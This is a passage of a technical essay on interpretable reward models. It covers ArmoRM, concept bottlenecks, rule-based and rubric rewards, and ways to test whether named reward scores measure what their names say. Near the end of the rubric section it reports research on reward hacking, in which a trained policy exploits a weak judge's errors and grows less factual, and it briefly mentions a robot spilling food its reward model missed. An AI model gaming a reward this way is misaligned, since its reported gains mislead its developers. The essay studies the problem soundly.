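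ArmoRM's 19 ratings cover fewer than 19 distinct qualities. Helpfulness, complexity and instruction following each appear twice, and four of the ratings have names that don't identify any particular quality. Wang and colleagues kept the near-duplicates separate because different judges produced them. For example, 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback under different instructions. This is reasonable, but it means ArmoRM gives two helpfulness scores, one predicting how people would rate a response and the other predicting how GPT-4 would.

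Each response has ratings only from its own dataset, and the training loss skips any missing ratings. The layer therefore learned code readability only from programming examples, but it outputs a code readability score for every response, including a poem.

### The weight that counts

A gating network then takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any response, and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues wanted the weights to change with the prompt rather than stay fixed, so that safety counts for a lot when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and for little when a user wants help with mathematics.

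They also found that most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity. Since the gate can't produce a negative weight, the total would inherit a preference for long answers. They therefore subtract some of the predicted verbosity from each rating before combining them:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbose

R = Σ g_i r_i′

Here g_i is the gate's output for rating i. Each λ_i is a constant, chosen so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with predicted verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. Multiplying out gives the reward in terms of the original ratings:

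R = Σ g_i r_i − (Σ g_i λ_i) r_verbose

For every rating except verbosity, the final weight is the gate's output. For verbosity it is g_verbose − Σ g_i λ_i, which can be negative. The following example has only three ratings and invented numbers:

| Rating | Gate's output | λ | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Verbosity | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 − (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.20) = −0.42 |

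The λ for verbosity is 1 because only subtracting the whole rating removes its correlation with itself. If the correction also applies to the verbosity rating, as the formula implies, the corrected rating is always zero, so the gate's output for verbosity has no effect.

Suppose a concise response has predicted ratings of 0.70 for helpfulness, 0.80 for correctness and 0.30 for verbosity, and a padded one has 0.75, 0.80 and 0.70. Using the gate's outputs as weights would give 0.65 for the concise response and 0.755 for the padded one. The actual rewards are 0.464 and 0.321, so the concise response scores higher.

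The code on RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, the model's download page, correctly multiplies the gate's output by a correction matrix to get the final weights. But the model also returns the uncorrected gate output as a separate value, which a user could easily mistake for the final weights.

In a post introducing the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues list the three largest final weights for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful": 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. The gate gave its largest weight to a rating learned from programming examples, although the prompt has nothing to do with code. It may weight this score heavily because the score helps to rank answers to such prompts, but readers can't tell from the name why it would help.

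The negative weight on verbosity, −0.109, also doesn't establish that ArmoRM prefers short answers. Most of the other ratings rise with predicted verbosity, and the correction is meant to cancel that effect. ArmoRM may still favor longer or shorter answers on a particular kind of prompt, because the correction's constants come from one dataset and the gate changes the mix of ratings with each prompt.

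### What the names leave open

Because every rating is a weighted sum of the same hidden state, the total is too. If a_i is the final weight on rating i for a given prompt, then

R = Σ a_i (w_i · h) = (Σ a_i w_i) · h

For any one prompt, ArmoRM is therefore an ordinary reward model with a linear head. Its 19 lists of weights combine into a single list of 4,096 weights that differs for each prompt. Swapping the names "honesty" and "coherence" would not change any reward.

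The names influenced only the fitting of the linear layer, because the frozen backbone had already learned its hidden states from preferences. If the backbone represents little more than "this looks like a good answer", that one signal would partly predict most of the ratings, and the 19 scores would largely repeat it under different names. The architecture doesn't rule this out, but audits of the individual scores and studies of the model's internal components can be used to investigate whether it has happened.

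The gate is harder to interpret than the layer below it. A user can print the weights it assigns for any prompt, but the network that produces them has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or roughly six million parameters. A developer can see that code complexity received a weight of 0.199, but not what in the prompt caused it.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs in which a reward model should score the preferred response higher. The overall score is a weighted average of five categories, with the older test sets counting half as much as the others.

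| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model that supplied the backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| 19 ratings, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| 19 ratings, gating network | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

The gated model nearly matched one with 340 billion parameters, which scored 89.3. These scores are no longer exceptional. In January 2025, RLHFlow reported 95.4% for a reward model based on decision trees.

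The fixed-weight version is the easiest to interpret because it uses the same 19 weights for every prompt, but it gained only 1.3 points over the original model. Replacing the fixed weights with a gate added another 4.1 points, so most of the improvement came from the least interpretable component. The comparison between fixed and gated weights is fair because both versions used the same ratings and training setup. Comparisons with the original Bradley-Terry model are less fair because it had neither the ratings nor the extra round of training on preferences.

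All of these numbers measure accuracy. The paper doesn't test whether the named scores match new ratings, or whether seeing the weights helps people predict a reward or find a fault. The synonym example in the post comes closest to such a test. Human raters gave the response 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 for the five HelpSteer qualities, and ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. The predictions are all too low, but they fall in roughly the right order, which is encouraging, though the example covers only one response.

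### Other ways to name, score and weight qualities

Several other designs add up named scores. One uses a network trained to predict ten concepts (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*). In another, a language model answers a separate question about each quality (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023, *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*). OpenAI used written rules for safety training (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates weights from how widely each rule's ratings vary. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new checklist for every prompt.

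| Design | Who names the qualities | What scores a response | Are the weights fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | The makers of the rating datasets | A linear layer trained on ratings by people and language models | No, a gate sets them for each prompt |
| Concept bottleneck | The researchers | A small network trained on GPT-4o's comparisons | No, a second network sets them for each prompt |
| Compositional preference model | The researchers | GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5, answering written questions | Yes, fitted to preference pairs |
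| Rule-based rewards | The researchers, following a safety policy | A language model, answering yes or no | Yes, fitted separately for each type of response the policy requires |
| ENCORE | Earlier researchers wrote 100 rules, and GPT-4 helped select ten | A model trained on ratings by Llama3-70B | Yes, calculated from the spread of the ratings |
| Rubrics as Rewards | A language model, separately for each prompt | A judge model | Yes for each category of importance, although the criteria change |

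### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck network first predicts human-readable concepts, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. Laguna and colleagues built a reward model of this kind with ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. As in ArmoRM, the reward is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and the weights depend on the prompt.

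They designed their experiments to avoid several weaknesses they saw in ArmoRM, including repeated concepts, incomplete ratings, a backbone already trained on the same preference data, and no evaluation of individual concepts. GPT-4o produced relative labels by judging which of two responses was better on each concept, so every pair could be labeled on all ten concepts in the same way.

Labelling everything is expensive, so the method chooses which label to request next. For each concept score, the network predicts a mean and a variance to indicate its uncertainty. The most successful rule is to request the label with the highest expected information gain. Suppose two plausible versions of the model give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that response A is more honest. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 bit, but each version has an entropy of only 0.47 bits.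 The expected information gain is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If both versions gave 0.5, the average would have the same entropy, but the expected gain would be zero because the label wouldn't favour either version.

Over five runs, this rule improved the accuracy of concept predictions faster than choosing labels at random did, while preference accuracy stayed about the same. Choosing labels by highest variance alone made little difference. Preference accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement, which is a good reason to measure concept accuracy separately.

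The experiment can't show that human preferences break down into these ten concepts, though. Laguna and colleagues generated the preference labels as a linear combination of the concept labels, so a weighted sum was the right form by construction. GPT-4o also supplied the concept labels used for evaluation, so "accuracy" means agreement with GPT-4o.

They also warn about leakage, where a concept score carries information that isn't part of the concept. Their network learns concepts and preferences at the same time, so the "coherence" score could become slightly better at predicting preferences by also encoding length. ArmoRM avoids this incentive because its rating layer was trained only on ratings, although its backbone had already learned from preferences.

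### Asking a language model about each quality

Go and colleagues wrote 13 questions about a response, such as whether it is factually correct or provides enough detail. A language model answers each on a scale from 1 to 10, so scoring these qualities doesn't require training a network on hidden states. Response length is the fourteenth feature. They rescale every feature to the same spread, then fit one fixed set of weights to preference pairs by logistic regression, which here amounts to fitting a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward.

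This makes it easy to break down a single decision. In one example, the question is what a person can create with Java programming. The first response is a sentence saying that the language is for creating applications, and the second is the single word "Robots". Multiplying the differences in their scores by the fitted weights shows that factuality contributes 0.42 to the first response's lead, enough detail 0.23, helpfulness 0.17 and attention to context 0.10. Factuality contributes most even though helpfulness has a larger weight, because the two responses differ more in factuality. The breakdown also gives a reason to question the label, since people can program robots in Java.

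Go and colleagues used two different language models as scorers, with the same questions and the same preference data:

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Fails to consider context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

The weights for detail and factuality are similar, but the weight for readability changes sign. The same people made the choices in both cases, so the weights can't simply describe what those people valued. They also depend on how each scorer interpreted the questions and how the regression divided credit among overlapping features. Most of the features are positively correlated, the same problem that made correctness and length hard to separate.

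The largest weight in the table, 0.420, rewards responses that take context into account, because a score of 10 on the underlying question means that the response does so. Its label, "fails to consider context", could suggest the opposite to somebody who doesn't read the question.

Go and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses and asked Claude 2 to compare it with a random one. On a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, the picks won 81% of the time when GPT-3.5 scored the features and 74% when Flan-T5 did, compared with 59% for a conventional reward model built on Flan-T5. But Flan-T5 achieved 71% when asked only about helpfulness and 75% with the best six features, compared with 74% with all 14. The differences among these three results are within the margin of error. Most of the advantage over the conventional model seems to come from asking a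 language model for a judgement, rather than from dividing the judgement into parts.

### Rules written by the developer

OpenAI's rules are narrower and therefore easier to check. Mu and colleagues started from a policy on how a chatbot should handle unsafe requests and broke it into statements such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities, along with a few broader categories such as "ideal", are the features of a linear reward.

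Scores could be inaccurate even when the statements were narrow. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%.

The weights also mean something different here. The rule-based reward is added to the score of a conventional reward model, trained only on helpfulness, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the total ranks responses as the policy requires. For each pair, the loss is

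loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

Suppose the policy ranks a polite refusal above a response with forbidden content, but the helpfulness model scores the forbidden response 2 points higher. The rules must then favour the refusal by at least 3 points to bring the loss to zero. If the helpfulness model scored both responses equally, 1 point would be enough. A large weight may therefore reflect how badly the helpfulness model ranks such responses rather than how serious the developers consider the violation. The total score is also only partly readable, because the helpfulness score remains opaque.

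Human evaluators found that a policy trained this way avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of responses and avoided unnecessary refusals in 97.0%. A policy trained on human safety comparisons instead scored 100% and 84.7%. An earlier version of that human-data model had refused every safe request in the test set, because the comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals. Mu and colleagues argue that rules avoid this error because the reward penalises unnecessary refusals directly. They expect explicit rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

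### Weights calculated from entropy

Li and colleagues calculate the weights with a formula instead of fitting them. Llama3-70B rates responses on ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination, and a smaller model learns to predict the ratings. The weight of rule k is proportional to exp(−H_k/2), where H_k is the entropy of its ratings. Rules whose ratings are concentrated on a few values have low entropy, so they get more weight than rules whose ratings are spread evenly over the scale. If there were only two rules, with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, their weights would be 62% and 38%.

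The method is based on the observation that, among these ten rules, those with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response people preferred, with a correlation as strong as −0.96 on one dataset. On RewardBench's safety tasks, the entropy-based weights scored 88.5, compared with 86.0 for a gate like ArmoRM's and 85.5 for equal weights. Li and colleagues also consider fixed weights more transparent than a gate. Their result suggests that readable weights needn't reduce accuracy when all the prompts concern a single topic such as safety, where the best weights may vary less from prompt to prompt.

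However, these weights don't measure each rule's importance. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and receives the largest possible weight, although it never affects a comparison. A rule that gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one is perfectly accurate, but has the highest entropy possible for a two-valued rating. Li and colleagues' proof that high-entropy rules receive almost no weight in ordinary training assumes that such rules don't rate better responses higher, which isn't true of every high-entropy rule. The correlation is an empirical finding about their rules and data.

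### Checklists for each prompt

Many developers now use rubrics, lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer, and can also supplement automatic checks where they exist. The basic reward is again a weighted sum, divided by the total weight:

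reward = Σ (weight × 1 if the criterion is met, otherwise 0) / Σ weights

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each type, and a response avoids the pitfall and meets every other criterion except the optional one, its reward is 2.6/2.9, or 0.90.

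Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the whole rubric to the judge model and asking for one overall score. This produced the best results, but nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria. They describe explicit weights as more interpretable but hard to tune. Using the same list of general criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics tailored to each prompt. Tailored rubrics can show why one response earned its score, but they don't provide a single list of the qualities rewarded across prompts.

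Later designs add components that the weights don't describe. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images accurately, a response that falls into a confirmed pitfall loses the credit for everything else, even if it meets criteria worth 90% of the total weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several language models propose criteria and uses ordinary code to check some of them, such as whether a piece of text matches a known target. The judge has no discretion over those criteria, but a language model must still assess the rest.

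*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses four criteria based on experts' grading, with fixed weights, and argues that a low reward can be traced to a specific criterion. The arithmetic does show which criterion lowered the reward, but this explanation is only as reliable as the judge's verdict on that criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests that reliability directly by removing from a response the evidence a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

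In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges get individual criteria wrong by comparing several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as their judge, agreed with the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-5 agreed on 93% of each.

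As training progressed, the weaker judge's errors accounted for more of the policy's apparent gains. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge marked as newly satisfied at each stage of training. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit when a response contained only one of the two things a criterion required.

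A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy had improved mainly in completeness and had become less factually correct, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to failures not listed in the rubrics. The robot in the Feeding task similarly spilled food that its reward model couldn't detect.

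## What would show that a factor measures what its name says?

Renaming ArmoRM's scores would not change any reward, so evidence that a name is accurate has to come from outside the model, usually from human ratings of the same responses. Psychologists similarly check whether a questionnaire measures anxiety or only a general tendency to complain.

### Four tests of a label

| Test | Statistic | Rival explanation it rules out |
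|---|---|---|
| Agreement with independent ratings | Correlation between the score and people's ratings of that quality, on responses outside the training data | The score is noise, or the model memorised its training examples |
| No response to other qualities | The correlation that remains after accounting for ratings of other qualities | The score measures how good the response is in general |
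| Success on targeted pairs | Share of pairs in which the response with more of the quality gets the higher score | The score follows another quality that usually accompanies the named one |
| Stability on new data | The same statistics with other prompts, writers and raters | The score depends on a peculiarity of one dataset |

How closely a score can agree with ratings depends on how reliable the ratings are. The contractors who rated responses for *HelpSteer* (2023), the dataset behind five of ArmoRM's scores, received written criteria for every rating level and took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Even with such training, raters disagree. If two raters' ratings correlate at 0.6 and their errors are independent, a perfect measure of the quality would correlate with either rater at only √0.6, or about 0.77, so a score that reaches 0.7 is close to the maximum.

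High agreement is weak evidence by itself because good responses tend to be good in many ways at once. Suppose an "honesty" score correlates at 0.6 with honesty ratings and at 0.7 with ratings of overall quality, and the two kinds of rating correlate with each other at 0.8. The correlation between the score and honesty after accounting for overall quality is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.09

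Almost all the apparent agreement came from general quality.

Some overlap between scores is legitimate because the definitions overlap. In the rating form for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later dataset with the same five qualities, a response earns top marks for correctness only if it omits no necessary details and completes any task in the prompt. A response that leaves half the task undone will therefore lose marks for both correctness and helpfulness. A useful test compares the correlation between the model's two scores with the correlation between the two human ratings. If the scores are much more strongly correlated than the ratings, the model may have blurred a distinction that people made, although random error in the ratings also produces such a gap.

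A factor's name can also be accurate on one dataset but not on another. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained only on helpfulness data with models trained only on harmlessness data. The helpfulness models did best on standard tests of helpfulness. But on adversarial tests, which penalise responses that look helpful but are imprecise, the harmlessness models did better, including on factuality and following precise instructions.

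Testing many scores on many datasets can produce false alarms by chance. With 19 scores and ten conditions there are 190 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about nine or ten would look significant even if there were no real effects. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which checks whole reward models under ten kinds of perturbation, corrects for this with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The procedure sets a stricter threshold so that false alarms make up only a small expected share of the reported findings. An audit of named scores needs the same correction.

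### How to build targeted pairs

HelpSteer2 is convenient for building targeted pairs. As *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes, it contains 10,679 prompts with two responses each, and every response has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The ratings run from 0 to 4. To build pairs for one quality, an auditor subtracts one response's ratings from the other's and keeps the pair if the gap is at least 2 on the target and at most 1 on everything else. The following gaps are invented:

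| Pair | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Verbosity |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Helpfulness |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None, because two qualities differ widely |

The auditor then counts how often the score being tested is higher for the response with more of the target quality. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

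Beating 50% isn't enough, because the small gaps that the rule allows in other qualities may tend to favour the more helpful response. Suppose the more helpful response is also one point more correct in 60% of the helpfulness pairs, equally correct in 30%, and one point less correct in 10%. A score that measured only correctness, with ties broken at random, would rank the more helpful response higher in 75% of pairs (the 60%, plus half of the 30%). An auditor can prevent this by keeping as many pairs in which the more helpful response is less correct as pairs in which it is more correct, which brings the correctness score back to 50%. Requiring a gap of zero on every other quality also works, but leaves fewer pairs. An auditor can also have a language model rewrite a response so that only one quality changes, as in *RATE*.

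A score that measures what its name says should beat the model's other named scores on the pairs meant to test it, as well as simple alternatives such as a word count and an ordinary reward model's single score. If there are five scores, each with its own set of pairs, each score should do best on its own set and stay close to 50% on the other four. The comparison also needs enough pairs. If a score is right on 67% of 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 74%, so another score's 71% is not clearly better.

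### An audit of ArmoRM's scores

A forum post from 2026 applied several of these tests to ArmoRM. The auditor counted only 1 of the 19 scores as valid on hh-rlhf, a collection of human comparisons from Anthropic, but 17 on RewardBench. The auditor concluded that whether a named score can be interpreted depends on the data used to test it. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under its rule against work written with language models, and several of the post's claims failed when checked.

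The post includes results for scores called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but Wang and colleagues list all 19 of ArmoRM's ratings and none has any of those names. The auditor may well have run the real model and attached the wrong names to its outputs. If so, other names could be wrong too, and testing whether a score matches its name is worthless if the name is mistaken. The five HelpSteer names are on the list, and the results for verbosity and complexity fit those two names, so only these five scores are worth interpreting, though this still assumes that each name is attached to the right output.

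The hh-rlhf result has a different problem. The auditor used the first 800 pairs and described them as a mixture, with people choosing the more helpful response in some and the less harmful one in others. But the dataset keeps the two kinds in separate folders, and the harmlessness folder comes first, with more than 42,000 training pairs. Unless the auditor reordered the data, the first 800 pairs included no helpfulness comparisons.

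A factor can get low numbers on this test even if it measures what its name says. When someone asks for help with a crime, the less harmful response may be a short refusal and the more harmful one a detailed plan. A good verbosity score should be higher for the plan, which counts as a mistake if the test is to pick the response people preferred.

| Score | hh-rlhf, preferred response | HelpSteer2, better response overall | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs | Number of targeted pairs |
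|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 200 |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% | Not stated |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 82 |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% | 35 |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% | 200 |

The 39% and 95% figures for verbosity measure different things, although the auditor treats the rise from one to the other as a recovery. The 39% is how often people preferred the response that ArmoRM scored as more verbose. The 95% is how often ArmoRM and human raters agreed about which response was more verbose, so it is the only one of the two that tests whether the factor measures verbosity.

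The same confusion affects the count of 17 valid scores on RewardBench. To count as valid, a score had to be higher for the preferred response in at least 65% of pairs and pass two further checks on the size and significance of the difference. The two scores that failed, complexity (50.4%) and verbosity (53.9%), are the two with the best evidence for their names on targeted pairs. The auditor also applied the rule inconsistently, counting 18 of 19 scores as valid on the overall HelpSteer2 pairs even though four of the five in the table fall below 65%.

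The targeted pairs give reasonable evidence that the verbosity score tracks something close to verbosity. The 95% result comes from 200 pairs, so its confidence interval is about 92% to 98%. The post doesn't compare the score with a word count, which might do almost as well. These pairs also can't fully separate verbosity from length. If verbosity means using more words than the question needs, then 200 words are verbose for naming a capital city but not for explaining a war. Two responses to the same prompt answer the same question, so the longer one will usually be more verbose. An auditor would have to compare responses across prompts to separate the two. The evidence on complexity is also encouraging but rests on 35 pairs, with a confidence interval of 74% to 97%.

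Helpfulness, correctness and coherence did much worse, at about two thirds. On the helpfulness pairs, four of ArmoRM's other outputs scored 71% or 72%, compared with 67% for the helpfulness score. The names in the post don't reliably identify these four, and one could be ArmoRM's second helpfulness rating, which it learned from UltraFeedback. The differences are only eight or ten pairs out of 200, too few to conclude that the helpfulness score is worse than the other four. But it should have beaten them if it measures what its name says, and it did not.

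The scores also overlap heavily. Across the 1,600 responses in the hh-rlhf pairs, the rank correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.77 between complexity and verbosity. Yet the auditor found that ArmoRM's 19 lists of weights point in almost unrelated directions. This can happen when a few entries of the hidden state vary much more than the others. Suppose a hidden state has two independent entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One score is their sum, and another is the first minus the second. The weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, but the scores have a correlation of 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first entry dominates both. Comparing lists of weights therefore can't show that two scores measure different things.

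ArmoRM was not trained on HelpSteer2, so the targeted pairs test its scores on new responses. But HelpSteer2 rates the same five qualities on the same scale as HelpSteer, which was used to train those scores. A stricter test of stability would use ratings from people who define a quality such as coherence differently.

### What a probe can establish

For each of the 19 scores, the auditor also trained a probe to predict from ArmoRM's hidden state whether the score was above or below its median. The probes were right 74% to 92% of the time, which the auditor took as a sign that the model had learned something real for each score.

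The result was close to guaranteed. ArmoRM calculates each score as a weighted sum of the same hidden state, so the hidden state must contain the score. A linear probe with access to all 4,096 numbers and enough examples could learn the same weights and be right almost every time. The auditor's probes probably fell short because they used a version of the hidden state compressed to 50 numbers. A probe could learn to predict the "coherence" score even if that score used random weights, because the procedure doesn't involve the meaning of the word "coherence".

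Predicting human ratings is a better use of a probe. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MRMBench, from six such tasks. The harmlessness task uses labels from a safety dataset, and the tasks for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity use HelpSteer. For each task, they froze the reward model, trained a linear classifier on its last hidden state with about 10,000 to 15,000 examples, and tested it on about 1,000 others. The easy version merges the original rating levels into two labels, such as "helpful" and "unhelpful", and the hard version has three.

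One of the models they tested, FsfairX, is the reward model that Wang and colleagues name on ArmoRM's download page as their starting point. Because Wang's team froze its backbone, the probes use the same hidden states as ArmoRM's scores. The table gives accuracy on the easy version.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
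| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best reward model by average | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| FsfairX, ArmoRM's backbone | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.8 | 79.5 | 76.4 |
| RM-Gemma-2B, a small reward model | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 |

On the hard version, the best average was 67.0% and FsfairX reached 64.0%. Wang, Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their hidden states, though no single model captures every quality well.

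The paper doesn't report the accuracy of always giving the most common label, and its conclusion needs that comparison. RM-Gemma-2B's results may indicate this accuracy. On harmlessness, it scored 54.5% with two labels and 45.5% with three. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if its classifier had called every response harmful in the two-label version and every response harmless in the three-label version. If its other two-label scores also come from constant answers, always giving the same answer would be right 71.7% of the time on helpfulness, 74.5% on correctness and 90.9% on complexity. By these estimates, FsfairX scores below the constant answer on all five HelpSteer qualities and clearly beats it only on harmlessness.

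This reading isn't certain. Wang, Huo and colleagues put the more common helpfulness label at about 58% after merging, so a constant answer should not be right 71.7% of the time. The published table may also contain an error, since UltraRM-13B has nearly the same six numbers as RM-Gemma-2B, with five of them in different columns. Until someone reports the missing baseline, MRMBench offers good evidence that the hidden states contain information about harmlessness, but little evidence that they contain information about the other five qualities.

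They also trained ten reward models on varying amounts of preference data and used each one to train a policy. For every quality, reward models with higher probe accuracy produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8. But more data could improve everything at once, so these correlations don't show, for example, that a policy became more coherent because its reward model captured coherence.

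Testing whether a reward model's "coherence" score measures coherence requires comparing that score with human coherence ratings. Training a probe to predict the ratings from the model's hidden state is not enough, because the probe fits its own weights. If it predicts the ratings well, the hidden state contains the relevant information, but the model's score may use different weights and measure something else.

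Wang, Huo and colleagues use the same hidden states to explain individual rewards, a method they call inference-time probing. For each quality, they cluster the hidden states of sample responses and record each cluster's centre. When the reward model scores a new response, they measure the distance from its hidden state to every centre. They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centres as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. In one of their examples, the hidden state of a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb is close to those centres.

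Distance measures how closely a response resembles the examples, not whether the reward model relies on the property they are meant to represent. The harmlessness examples come from a safety dataset, so a dangerous request would probably lie near them because of its topic, whether or not the reward model uses that information. The method does seem useful for deciding which rewards to ignore during policy training. When the researchers ignored rewards for responses that were far from every centre, the resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, against 57.4% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. This suggests that rewards are less reliable for unfamiliar responses, which would be useful to know even if all six names were wrong.

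### When a score carries more than its name

Even a score that agrees well with human ratings can be affected by leakage, the problem Laguna and colleagues warn about. The final layer of a concept bottleneck receives the concepts as continuous numbers, and small differences between those numbers can carry hidden information about the final label.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate it with a network that learns two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if either concept is present. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, and the network produces these scores:

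| Concept 1 present | Concept 2 present | Label | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score identifies concept 1 perfectly. But scores of 0.1 and 0.3 also distinguish whether concept 2 is present, so this score alone is enough to determine the label.

Mutual information measures the extra content as the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The true value of concept 1 provides 0.31 bits about the label, while the score for concept 1 provides 0.81 bits. The excess of 0.50 bits is concepts-task leakage. The true values of the two concepts provide no information about each other, so the 0.50 bits that the score for concept 1 provides about concept 2 are interconcept leakage.

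In a reward model, the final label is the response people prefer, so the hidden signal could be length or anything else that helps predict preferences. Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: concept representations that can hold too much information, an incomplete list of concepts, a final layer of the wrong form, and too little training on the concepts themselves. Their example of an incomplete list is a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training pushes the model to encode that information in a score such as tumour grade. A list of ten or 19 qualities is unlikely to cover everything people want from a chatbot, so training can push a reward model to encode missing information in the same way.

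Researchers have proposed several measurements:

- Parisini and colleagues turn the two excesses into scores, and report that these strongly predict how a model behaves when a person corrects its concepts.
- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the label, then predicts the label from only the least relevant ones. If the learned scores do better than the true values, they contain leaked information.
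- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled concepts contain no information about the input or the final label, so a model that still predicts the label well must be getting around them. A second test replaces a trained model's concept scores with the true values. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something else in the scores.

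The shuffling test would suit ArmoRM. If a version trained on shuffled ratings still predicted preferences well, the named ratings would not explain its accuracy. The replacement test is harder to interpret because human ratings are coarse and noisy. A model's predicted rating may be smoother and more accurate than a single rater's 3 out of 4, and so may predict preferences better without any leakage. The mutual information scores have the same problem.

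Low leakage doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single number. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain the label it predicts.

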